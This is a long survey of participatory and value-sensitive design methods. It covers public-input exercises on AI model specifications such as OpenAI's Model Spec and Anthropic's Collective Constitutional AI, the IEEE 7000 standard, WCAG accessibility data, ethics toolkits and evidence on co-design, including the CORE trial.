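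OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants saw example answers to prompts OpenAI had chosen, not the Spec itself, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four fifths of people approve of the Spec. OpenAI also concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so the model may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like.

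OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but a researcher couldn't read the responses of a million people.

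Staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, describes one change that the company adopted and two that it did not:

- **Political content for a broad audience (adopted).** The new wording makes clear that the model may write such content whatever the topic, politician or party, provided it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
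- **Political content tailored to particular people (not adopted).** Many participants wanted the model to do more of this. OpenAI cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- **Erotica for consenting adults (deferred).** A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and better safeguards first.

The adopted change mainly clarified something the Spec already allowed. On the other two subjects, participants did not get what they wanted, at least at first. OpenAI may well have been right about political targeting, because participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored leaflet looks harmless even though millions of them could affect an election. But the company could have put that argument to the participants and asked them again. It acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them.

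### Recording people's reasons

A ranking doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the criteria that the same 1,000 or so people had rated and written for OpenAI. Ratings ranged from −10, for something the model should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

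Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants' criteria included leaving out moral or religious commentary, explaining the Islamic context, and pointing out the drawbacks for women. The full dataset keeps these disagreements. A shorter version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views.

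In a follow-up study, 982 people, about 300 of them new to the project, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. People's stated reasons therefore predict their choices, though only modestly for individuals. Critics who dispute a criterion can also remove it and check whether one model still scores higher than another.

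Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, however, so they had no chance to learn from them. Moral graph elicitation, a method from the non-profit Meaning Alignment Institute, asks people to compare their reasons. It works roughly like this:

1. A participant considers how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request.
2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to in that situation, and writes this up as a short description.
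3. Other participants see pairs of these descriptions and judge whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser.
4. Software draws each description as a point and each such judgement as an arrow from the less wise to the wiser one. The descriptions that these judgements favour most should guide the model in similar situations.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's mistake. One participant would consider what the hospital's rules require, another whether a patient could still come to harm, and a third whether the colleague feels able to admit the mistake. If many people judge that moving from the first concern to the second is a gain in wisdom, the second gets more weight, even if only a few thought of it themselves.

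This is probably a better guide than a count of first reactions, because people can recognise a good reason they hadn't considered. But a judgement about wisdom is still only a fact about the people who make it, so the is-ought objection to VSD also applies. The method also depends on the interviewing chatbot to describe people's concerns accurately, and a participant might accept an inaccurate description because it sounds better than what they meant.

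### Who chooses the question?

Better methods of gathering public input don't help if the company asks about the wrong thing. In Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and whether the chatbot should exist was not up for discussion. The team also removed suggestions that a constitution couldn't carry out, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. Removing them was reasonable for an experiment on training, but some participants may have cared more about reporting illegal activity than about a friendly tone.

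Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI in private and without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Neither company asked about a pause in its exercise, so someone who favoured one could vote on hundreds of statements about how a chatbot should behave and have no way to express that view.

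A company can also ignore the public input it collects. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "right to AI", the right of individuals and communities to help govern the systems that shape their lives. They describe four tiers of public involvement and put company-led input on the second, one above being a customer, because the company still largely controls how the model behaves. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power over the decision.

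The objection seems right about power, but it doesn't show that the exercises were worthless. Anthropic's experiment added a principle that the company might otherwise have left out, and OpenAI learned where its rules were unclear. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments consider a larger question, how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. Companies would then no longer choose the question, but they or governments would still have to carry out the result.

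### The participatory ceiling

Even a company that wanted to share control would find it difficult. Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much meaningful control communities can have over foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different applications. People give the most useful advice about a system when they know where and how they will use it, and a foundation model has no particular setting until someone builds on it. A nurse can say what a summary of a patient's night should contain, but she has much less to say about how a model should balance caution against helpfulness in general, and her opinion would be one among a billion.

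As a remedy, Suresh and colleagues propose a middle layer for each domain, between the foundation model and the applications. In health care, for example, hospitals, nurses and patients' groups could agree on shared data, tests and rules that every medical application would have to use. A team could once again list the stakeholders, and one group's work could serve many products.

In *Participatory AI* (2025), Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, including UTOPIA's Susanne Bødker, also focus on systems built on top of foundation models. They point out that training a foundation model can cost more than a billion dollars, which no community-based process can realistically raise. They think participatory design has the most effect where people adapt a model to a particular kind of work. However, they note that Suresh and colleagues do not set out a comprehensive design process.

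A middle layer is probably the best place to use most of the participatory design techniques, but it can't change everything about how the model behaves. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, developers and users can override defaults such as tone and level of detail, but not the hard rules. If nurses needed the model to discuss something that a hard rule prohibited, hospitals couldn't allow it even if they all agreed. The company that supplies the model can also replace it with one that behaves differently. And many people take a question about a divorce or a rash directly to a chatbot, with no hospital or newspaper in between. The company's defaults matter most for them, so public input on the foundation model is still needed.

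### Does publishing the rules constrain a company?

OpenAI's defence, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that published rules limit what it can do because they "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". They also let outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or what the company intended. The company reports that it has made many changes because of public feedback, and it has released a set of tests for checking models against the Spec.

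This constrains OpenAI, though only to a limited extent. If the company dropped its rule against tailored political persuasion, journalists could compare the two versions and ask why. It also published its reasons for rejecting the participants' view, so critics can dispute those reasons. If the survey had not been published, nobody outside the company would have known about the disagreement.

But the only penalty is embarrassment. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Members of the public can comment but not vote. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt the public's proposals for higher-ranking rules, so people have the least influence over the rules that nobody can override. Employers in Norway, by contrast, couldn't drop their data agreements whenever they liked.

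### Tracing and enforcing participation

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a machine-readable record of who took part, how organisers recruited them, what they consented to and what they were paid. The ledger would also link each contribution to any resulting change in the system, and each change to a test that engineers can run again on later versions.

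Two further parts are "capability vouchers" and "participation credits". The vouchers would let authorised community representatives restrict or pause a particular function. The credits would financially reward people whose tests remain useful, for instance by catching a fault in a new release.

Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents what a new square might look like, and a group of wheelchair users complains that it keeps drawing steps. The ledger numbers their complaint and links it to the engineers' fix, which is linked in turn to a test that generates fifty squares and counts those without a step-free route. A year later the supplier installs a new model, the steps come back, and the tool fails the test. The group uses its voucher to pause the tool until the supplier fixes the problem.

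Without the ledger, the group would have to notice the problem and complain again. The same kind of record would help with general-purpose models. For the disability principle in Claude 3, it could have linked the original public statements to the final wording and to a test for every later Claude model. Anyone could then have checked whether the public's input still had an effect after Anthropic rewrote the constitution.

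Mushkani bases the design on documents from four urban AI projects, one of which collected 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations on images of public spaces. These projects described participation mostly in ordinary prose, which made it hard to tell which contributions led to which changes. So far Mushkani has checked that records fit the proposed format and has planned an evaluation. Nobody has yet shown that the ledger gives participants more influence. Paying for tests could also encourage people to submit many trivial ones.

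The tracing looks transferable, since software teams already record changes and rerun old tests. But the vouchers work only within an organisation that has agreed to honour them. A city can write them into its contract with a supplier and refuse to buy from a company that won't accept them. Individual chatbot users have no such contract to negotiate, and it makes almost no difference to the company if one of them stops using the chatbot.

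## Making the methods routine in organisations

Most of the projects described so far involved researchers who knew the methods well. In an ordinary company, a product manager has to meet a launch date, and perhaps nobody has heard of VSD. Friedman and colleagues' list of VSD's unsolved problems includes what such a company would need: guidance for every stage of a project, a way to fit VSD into existing engineering methods, and clear roles. Sarah Spiekermann, who helped write that part of the list, was also vice-chair of a working group drafting a standard to fill these gaps.

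### IEEE 7000 step by step

In 2021 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. Spiekermann recalls in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society) that she wrote the first draft in 2017. She calls the approach behind it value-based engineering.

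Spiekermann and Winkler use the example of an app that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. With a few invented details, it can illustrate the whole process:

1. **Concept of operations.** The team describes how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect. For the app, that includes the customers, the sales staff and the supplier of the tracking equipment.
2. **Value elicitation.** Stakeholders answer questions drawn from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, as the Vienna students did. The team sorts the answers into clusters, each with a core value and the qualities that serve or undermine it. "Helpfulness", for example, might include getting an assistant quickly and finding one's way around. The team then fills gaps from the law and from philosophy, because customers who care about privacy rarely mention everything that data-protection law covers.
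3. **Prioritisation.** Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters by seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the company treats people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking.
4. **Ethical value requirements.** The team turns each quality into a requirement, with a testable threshold where possible. One might be that laypeople can understand what they are consenting to. Some requirements are for managers, since a help button is useless if the shop doesn't hire enough staff to respond.
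5. **Risk-based design.** The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, and designs a control against it. If the shop might sell records of customers' movements, the control could be to delete them when the customer leaves. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, and records any remaining risk.

A numbered record, the Value Register, links each core value to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. If a manager later wants to keep records of customers' movements, an engineer can look up why the app deletes them. This chain resembles a value hierarchy but adds threats and continues after release, when the team checks whether the expected values appeared. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work but is not solely responsible for the ethics.

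An outsider could follow these steps, but two teams may well get different results. Spiekermann and Winkler report that one group of students read a list of values that included privacy, then named privacy as the most important issue for the shop. Another group read no list, visited the shop, talked to older customers and chose helpfulness. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning against starting from lists, though they expect the ranking stage to correct some of the difference, because legal duties should move privacy back up the ranking. But only the second group visited the shop, and the visit may have mattered more than the list.

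They say the method doesn't treat values as trade-offs. In practice, though, the ranking determines what developers work on first. If the money runs out after developers add the help button but before they add the deletion rule, the company has traded privacy for helpfulness. They also don't explain who decides if the executives and the stakeholder representatives want different rankings.

### What a claim to conform covers

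The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes the standard as "a set of processes". A company that conforms can therefore say that it consulted stakeholders, ranked their values, derived requirements and kept a record, but conformity alone doesn't establish that its product is fair or private. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for either value. The IEEE also warns that its standards do not guarantee safety, security or protection of health.

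The company sets its own thresholds, too. Suppose it decides that a consent screen is comprehensible if half the test users understand it. It could follow every process, meet its own requirement and still confuse the other half. The record would still be useful, because a regulator or journalist who obtained it could see that the company had considered comprehension and accepted a 50% threshold. Without a record, the company could claim that nobody had thought of the problem.

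According to its introduction, the standard is easier to apply in an organisation with an open culture, senior leaders committed to ethical values, and enough time and money for the work. Such organisations probably need the standard less than others do.

### Who has used it

Most of the early case studies come from Spiekermann's own university in Vienna. In the telemedicine case, the start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that a company should start using the method as early as possible. A company with an existing product can still use it, but must be prepared for heavy investment, often including a new architecture. It may also have to give up suppliers that won't open their systems to inspection.

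The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method meant an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". A change that large might deter other managers from starting, but he said he would "definitely use it again" because it put stakeholders' values ahead of the founders'.

The Austrian consultancy msg Plaut has also used the standard commercially. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, one of its managers describes workshops for Austria's largest private education provider, which was getting new business software with an AI assistant. The firm reports that the workshops uncovered risks early and built trust with the client's works council. Commercial use is better evidence that the standard is spreading than another university project would be, but the manager doesn't name any feature that changed because of the workshops.

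Other uses are scattered. *Value-based engineering*, an encyclopedia entry from 2026, mentions an evaluation of the City of Vienna's online platform for residents and an ethical assessment of cultured meat and seafood. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025), who drew on interviews about the standard, still wrote of its "early adoption". No public count of companies that follow the standard seems to exist, and the known cases suggest a small group of users, many of them in Austria.

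In *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, Winkler (2023) points out that nobody has developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks, so case studies can't show which one works better. Winkler, who helped write the standard, ran an experiment in which people who derived system requirements from values wrote fewer functional requirements (descriptions of what a system does) than those who started from goals or user requirements. Users may not be worse off as a result, but this could worry a company that measures progress in features.

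### Fitting the standard into short development cycles

Many software teams use agile methods, in which they build and release a product in short cycles instead of specifying it fully at the start. Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer (2024), in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, compared these methods with the IEEE 7000 standard. They found that three of the standard's five processes had no direct agile counterpart: exploring the context, risk-based design and record-keeping.

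Their remedy adds two clauses to the user story, a sentence in which agile teams describe a feature and its benefit. The first clause lists the values the feature promotes, and the second lists those it reduces. For the fashion shop, a story might read: "As a customer, I want to call an assistant from my phone so that I get help quickly, and that helpfulness is promoted, accepting that privacy is reduced."

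The last clause requires a developer to state a downside that the usual format leaves out. It is quick enough to write even in a busy week, though a developer in a hurry could fill it in without talking to any customers. Zimmermann and colleagues also propose an ethical review at the end of each cycle, where someone else can question the entry. They tried automating part of the work with a program that searched code and documents for signs of harm to a value. This was technically feasible but raised ethical concerns of its own, and they decided it needed more research.

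### Activities or testable criteria

ISO 9241-210, a standard from the related tradition of user-centred design, also prescribes activities. A team has to understand the context in which people will use a product, specify what those users need, produce designs, and evaluate them against those needs, repeating these activities until the product is good enough. An auditor can ask for the interview notes, requirements and user test results. But like Norway's Working Environment Act, the standard doesn't specify what the outcome must be.

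The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set criteria for the finished page. One requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Another requires images to have text alternatives that software can read aloud to blind people. American law requires federal agencies to meet the guidelines. European law applies them to public bodies and, since June 2025, in effect to many private services, including online shops.

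Software can check some of the criteria, so researchers can measure how many websites fail them. In February 2026 WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, tested the home pages of the million most popular websites. It found detectable failures on 95.9% of them, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026). The share had fallen from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025 (Ott, 2026), so the 2026 rise reversed more than a third of a small improvement. The average page had 56.1 detected errors, up from 51 the year before (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, 2026).

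Most of these problems are easy to fix. In its previous survey, WebAIM (2025) found that six kinds of error made up 96% of the total. Text with too little contrast appeared on 79.1% of home pages, and images without a text alternative on 55.5%. An engineer can correct either with a small change. WebAIM's explanation is that organisations easily overlook how such barriers affect disabled people, and rank accessibility below other priorities.

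Pressure on an organisation may make a difference. In the 2025 survey, American government pages (those ending in .gov) had 19.6 errors on average, well under half the overall figure, while shopping sites had 71.2. The law is one possible reason for the government pages' lower figure. Another is that they tend to carry no advertising, and WebAIM found that pages using almost any of the popular advertising systems had more errors. The European rules for private services had applied for only eight months at the time of the 2026 survey, and its sample was worldwide, so the rise in errors is weak evidence of their effect.

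Testable criteria have the advantage that even a result as dismal as 95.9% can be measured. Nobody can run a similar scan for IEEE 7000 or ISO 9241-210, because nobody can tell from a finished product whether its makers interviewed anyone. If nearly every company ignored those two standards, or followed them only on paper, outsiders would have trouble finding out. With WCAG, a customer can test a page, show the failure to the company and, where the law applies, complain to a regulator.

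WebAIM warns that software can't detect every accessibility failure, so a page that passes the tests may still break the guidelines. A page that meets the guidelines may also be exhausting to use. In a comment on WebAIM's article, a reader who builds tools for people with limited pointer control says some of them need 10 to 15 seconds to click a button. They have to do this for the cookie banner on almost every new site, a problem the reader says accessibility audits ignore. Yet in the 2025 survey, sites using OneTrust, a common supplier of cookie banners, had fewer detected errors than average.

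A company could combine the two kinds of standard by using interviews and user tests to find problems like these, then writing criteria for the ones it can measure. One criterion for the banner might be that a visitor can refuse everything with one key press. It would be much harder to write measurable criteria for values such as dignity or friendship.

### What makes engineers raise values

For *Values Levers* (2013), Katie Shilton spent time in a university laboratory in Los Angeles to study how ethical questions came up in everyday technical work. The laboratory's members built phone apps that collected data about people's movements and habits. Shilton looked for "value levers", practices that "open new conversations about social values" (quoted in Chivukula, Li and colleagues, *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods*, 2023).

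Testing the apps on themselves was one such lever, because privacy can seem abstract to an engineer until she sees on a map where she slept last night. Other levers included working with people from different disciplines, meeting the university's rules for research on human subjects, and having a colleague on the team who kept bringing up values. None of these required the engineers to study moral philosophy, and most were part of work they had to do anyway.

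The laboratory was a favourable setting because its members were doing research and did not have to make a profit. Companies can copy some of the levers. They can easily require developers to use their own tracking app for a week, though this won't show them how the app would affect someone with a violent partner. A review board with the power to refuse a project, like those at universities, is a much bigger step for a company.

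Staff whose job is to promote ethics in technology companies often work under heavier pressure. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed such staff in Silicon Valley and found that they had to pursue ethics within the industry's existing beliefs, including its faith in markets and in technical solutions. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, identified three obstacles to this work:

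- Companies organised their work around product launches, and an ethical concern could delay one.
- Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, but ethical improvements were hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships through which staff had learned whom to persuade.

People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups. This evidence comes from interview studies, which can't show how common the problems are, but it helps explain why a willing engineer with a good method might still fail. Jan Gogoll, who studies ethics in agile development at the German research institute bidt, likewise argues that developers need time, resources and incentives as well as goodwill.

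*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of AI development teams, lists barriers that differ from those in earlier research: ambiguous regulation, limited understanding of ethical principles, and a lack of guidelines and tools. Better instructions could reduce all three, but they would do little to help an employee whose bonus depends on meeting a launch deadline.

### Toolkits for product teams

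Chivukula and colleagues collected 63 methods meant to help designers act ethically, and analysed how the published descriptions put ethics into practice, whom they addressed and what form their guidance took. They deliberately left out how designers use the methods, so the collection doesn't show how widely the methods are followed. Earlier research suggests that use can differ considerably from the published descriptions. Designers tend to pick up a method when the situation seems to call for it and adapt it freely.

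Recent toolkits for AI teams are designed to fit into existing work. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a kit that builds on VSD's Envisioning Cards. It has a library of eight AI capabilities, such as forecasting or detecting, and 24 cards about values and related harms. The first version was on a separate website. In a survey, 30 designers liked the content but found it awkward to leave their usual software to use it.

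The researchers then rebuilt the kit inside FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and added a map for placing conflicting values side by side. Twelve designers tried the new version and found it clear and useful for anticipating harms. The change removed an obstacle to using the kit, and any team can try the whiteboard version for free. However, the designers tested it in an exercise, without sales targets or a manager waiting for the result.

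In another exercise, 18 designers each chose a value and used generative AI to sketch a future AI product around it. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, found that the designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing what fulfilling the value would mean. A team with only an hour might therefore do better to start by asking what could go wrong than by listing ideals.

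Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, applied VSD to model cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI model's purpose, performance and limits. They examined 240 popular projects and developed a template of 217 items in eight groups, with a score for how complete a card is. Such a template is easier to check than a workshop because a second person can look for the same items. However, the score depends partly on how often existing projects report each item, and Yang and colleagues criticise those projects for reporting performance much more fully than risks. Developers could also get a high score by thoroughly documenting a harmful model.

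*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) makes a more general criticism, that the 27 AI ethics toolkits it examined give little guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. Suppose a designer uses the cards and finds that a hiring tool will probably disadvantage older applicants. She needs to know who can delay the launch, what evidence would persuade them, and whether she could lose her job for insisting. A toolkit could at least tell her to settle who can delay the launch before the project starts, by getting a named manager to agree in writing to respond to any serious harm the team finds. The manager could still decide to launch, whereas a union agreement can give employees' representatives rights that a single manager can't withdraw.

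## Measuring whether the methods work

Saying that a design method worked could mean that the design team followed it, that the team built something different because of it, or that people are better off as a result. A team can follow every step and still build what it would have built anyway, and a changed design may help nobody. Researchers know most about whether teams followed the method, because they can check this by reading published papers.

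### Did teams follow the method?

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched four online libraries for peer-reviewed papers from 1996 to 2016 that had VSD in the title, abstract or keywords, and added the papers listed on the VSD laboratory's website. They found 229 papers and could read 219. Of these, 106 came from related fields and used none of VSD's three kinds of investigation. Another 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed to particular methods, and 11 proposed extensions. That left 17 projects that had developed a technology with all three kinds of investigation.

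| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to address the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods described well enough to repeat | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits, identified in the conceptual work | 9 |
| Possible tensions between values | 7 |
| Going back and forth between investigations (iteration) | 4 |
| A specific or repeatable way to identify stakeholders | 3 |
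| A structured, repeatable way to deal with value tensions | 1 |

CodeCOOP was the only project that used a structured method, value dams and flows, to deal with tensions. CodeCOOP and Friedman's work on cookies were among the four projects that reported iteration.

The reference list shows that Friedman or Alan Borning co-wrote nine of the 17 papers, including three of the four that reported iteration. By this count, researchers working without either of them had completed only eight full projects in twenty years.

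For their review of VSD in AI, Cociancig and Heuer searched SCOPUS for abstracts containing "value sensitive design" and got 474 records from 2000 to 2024. They excluded 155 because the researchers had not carried out any VSD investigation. They also excluded studies that had altered VSD or built it into another method, which would probably rule out Zhu and colleagues' tool for Wikipedia. Of the 37 studies that remained, 21 included all three kinds of investigation, and one reported iteration.

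The drop from four iterating projects in 17 to one in 37 doesn't show that practice got worse, because the two samples differ too much. Winkler and Spiekermann counted only projects with all three kinds of investigation, while Cociancig and Heuer accepted studies with just one, which had much less to iterate between. Even if we compare the single iterating study with only the 21 that included all three kinds, the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be chance. The samples also overlap, since both include a 2006 paper on an interface for supervising missiles.

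The definition of iteration matters too. Many engineers would say a study iterated if it tested a prototype and refined it after feedback. Cociancig and Heuer cite several studies that did this, so they must have used a stricter definition.

Differences in how the reviews selected papers may also explain why they disagree about technical work. Cociancig and Heuer report that Gerdes and Frandsen's 2023 review of almost three decades of VSD found that researchers often neglected technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for AI. The 63 papers of pure analysis that Winkler and Spiekermann counted fit Gerdes and Frandsen's finding, at least up to 2016.

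Teams probably iterate more than their published papers show. A team that redid its interviews after a failed prototype may describe only the final round to save space, and a company may publish nothing. But researchers are less likely to write up failed projects, which makes practice look better than it is.

Participatory design has no agreed set of steps, so reviewers have looked at who took part and when. In a systematic review of 88 articles from design journals and conferences, Wacnik, Daly and Verma found that 65 described people taking part at several stages. Delgado and colleagues found that few of the AI projects they examined worked with the same people more than once, but this is a different measure, because a project can involve different people at each stage.

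Participatory design researchers have seldom checked whether they achieve the field's own aims. Bossen, Dindler and Iversen (2016), in *Evaluation in participatory design*, looked for explicit, systematic evaluations in the field's main conference from 1990 to 2014 and in special issues of journals. They found 143 papers and judged 66 of them relevant. Only 17 evaluated mutual learning, empowerment, democracy or the quality of work. These evaluations generally gave few details of their methods, and researchers, not participants, led them, even though the field exists to give participants a say.

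An earlier workshop paper, *Evaluation, sustainability and long-term effects of participatory design projects* (Bossen, Dindler and colleagues, 2012), suggests that such evaluations are rare because many projects set out to design a technology, provide a proof of concept or assess a technique. Once the prototype works, the project has met its goal, and nobody has planned or paid for a visit two years later.

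### Did the design change?

All 17 complete VSD projects proposed technical measures, such as encryption to protect security. But in 11 of them the researchers started from known features of existing technology and relied mostly on their own background knowledge, so an engineer who didn't use VSD might also have chosen encryption.

To know whether a method changed a design, someone has to find out what the same people would have built without it, and hardly anyone has tried. The Vienna study did not follow ideas through to a built design, and the feed experiments on X tested a finished design rather than the method used to produce it.

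Bratteteig and Wagner (2016), in *What is a participatory design result?*, ask whether users recognise their own contribution in the result. A team could easily check this by showing participants the finished system and asking them to identify something that is there because of them. An example would be only weak evidence of their influence, since a designer might have included the same thing anyway. If nobody can identify anything, the participation probably had little effect on the design.

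### Does involving users make software more successful?

The oldest evidence on outcomes comes from research on business software, where "user involvement" can mean anything from sitting on a committee to testing a finished screen. *User Involvement and MIS Success* (Ives and Olson, 1984) reviewed 22 studies and found that only 36% showed a positive effect. Ives and Olson concluded that managers would have to rely on intuition and experience until better studies appeared. A review of 19 later studies found a positive effect in 37%.

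Later reviewers were more favourable. In *The effect of user engagement on system success*, Hwang and Thorn (1999) combined 25 studies and found that users' participation correlated moderately with a system's quality, its use, users' satisfaction and the effect on the organisation, but only minimally with effects on individuals. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, He and King (2008) combined 82 studies and called participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It did more for people's attitudes and behaviour than for productivity.

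The largest of these reviews, Bano and Zowghi's *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (2014), counted results instead of combining them. Of 87 studies from 1980 to 2012, it classified 52 as reporting that user involvement contributed positively to system success, 12 as reporting a negative contribution and 23 as uncertain. An earlier version, *User involvement in software development and system success*, classified 59 of 87 studies as positive, 7 as negative and 21 as uncertain. That the same reviewers moved several studies between categories suggests that many of the results are hard to classify. Counting studies also gives a survey of 30 people the same weight as one of 3,000, and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

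How studies measure success is a bigger problem. Bano and Zowghi note that researchers often use acceptance and satisfaction, usually by asking users what they think of the system. Someone who spent months helping to design a system has reasons to like it that are unrelated to its quality. He and King similarly write that participation's effect on attitudes may come largely from the emphasis academics and consultants have placed on it, which leads people to expect it to help.

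Some studies that link user involvement to satisfaction come close to measuring the same thing twice. In one common definition, which Bano and Zowghi quote, involvement is a psychological state rather than an activity. Users are involved if they find the system important and personally relevant. People who find a system important will often be satisfied with it, whether or not anyone consulted them.

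A correlation can also arise because well-run companies both consult their users and build good software. On this evidence, participation probably makes people more willing to accept a system, but the evidence that it improves the system is much weaker.

### The CORE trial

Health researchers have gone further, because they are used to testing treatments against a comparison group. They usually use the term "co-design" for patients, staff and sometimes relatives redesigning a service together. One version, experience-based co-design, starts from patients' accounts of their care. More than 60 evaluations of this version had no control group, and many reported improvements.

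*The CORE study* (Palmer, Chondros and colleagues, 2021) reports the first randomised trial of co-design, which ran from 2013 to 2017 with nine teams supporting people with severe mental illness in the community in Victoria, Australia. Three teams, chosen at random, began co-design first, and two more groups of three followed at nine-month intervals. Teams still waiting to start served as the comparison group, and the interviewers who collected the results did not know which teams had started.

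Each team went through roughly these steps:

1. Interviewers phoned service users and carers and asked about a time when something went well and a time when something could have gone better.
2. Service users, carers and staff discussed the common problems in separate groups. They used bright sticky notes for strong feelings and pale ones for mild feelings.
3. Everyone who would take part in the design had six hours of training, which dealt partly with the power that staff have over service users.
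4. A mixed group met three times for two hours each. It mapped how the service handled one problem area, thought up improvements and wrote an action plan.
5. A second group reviewed the plan and worked out how the service would carry it out.

The trial is unusually informative because it has evidence on all three questions the company's finance department might ask. The teams followed the method, which people who had worked with service users and carers in Victoria had helped develop. Two researchers with experience of mental illness or caring ran the meetings, and participants said they valued being heard.

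The services changed, mostly in small ways. They recorded friendlier voicemail messages, published a calendar of events, put a feedback box near reception and arranged for a second worker to fill in when the usual one was on leave. Palmer and colleagues describe most of the changes as quick fixes or new procedures. One service added a peer worker for carers, but the role did not last. Several improvements put information on websites, which service users tended not to read.

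The service users were no better off on the trial's main measure. The 287 participants rated their own recovery on a scale from 24 to 120, covering matters such as hope, goals and willingness to ask for help. Scores averaged 86.5 before co-design began and 84.7 afterwards. Adjusted for time and for repeated measurements of the same people, the difference was −1.70 points (95% confidence interval −3.81 to 0.40). The researchers had designed the trial to detect an improvement of about 5.4 points. Quality of life did not change either.

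The confidence interval excludes an improvement of half a point or more, so the result can't be explained by a study too small to detect a real benefit. Palmer and colleagues offer several explanations: the changes to care may not have affected the parts that matter for recovery, participants had lived with mental illness for 18 years on average, and the trial left out the filmed interviews that this kind of co-design normally uses.

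The first explanation seems the most likely. A kinder voicemail message is worth having, but it probably wouldn't make someone with schizophrenia noticeably more hopeful about life. If the first explanation is right, we can learn little from the trial about co-design that leads to larger changes, such as a change in who decides on a person's treatment. The trial is still strong evidence against the assumption that a well-run process is enough.

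Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether a design method caused an improvement. *Interventions to Improve Social Climate in Acute Mental Health Inpatient Settings*, a review of ways to improve psychiatric wards, includes a study of a British ward that used experience-based co-design. Nineteen months later, patients rated the ward's atmosphere better on nearly every measure, while staff saw no improvement. The study had 28 participants, half of them patients, and no comparison ward, so the better patient ratings could have had another cause, such as a new ward manager.

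### Other trials

Most other trials of co-designed programmes test the programme rather than the co-design. In *The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults*, Zacharuk, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) screened more than 16,000 records and found eight studies. They could combine only two for their main result, a standardised difference of 0.28 (−0.13 to 0.69). This is the gap between the groups divided by the usual spread of scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The team rated the evidence as very low in quality.

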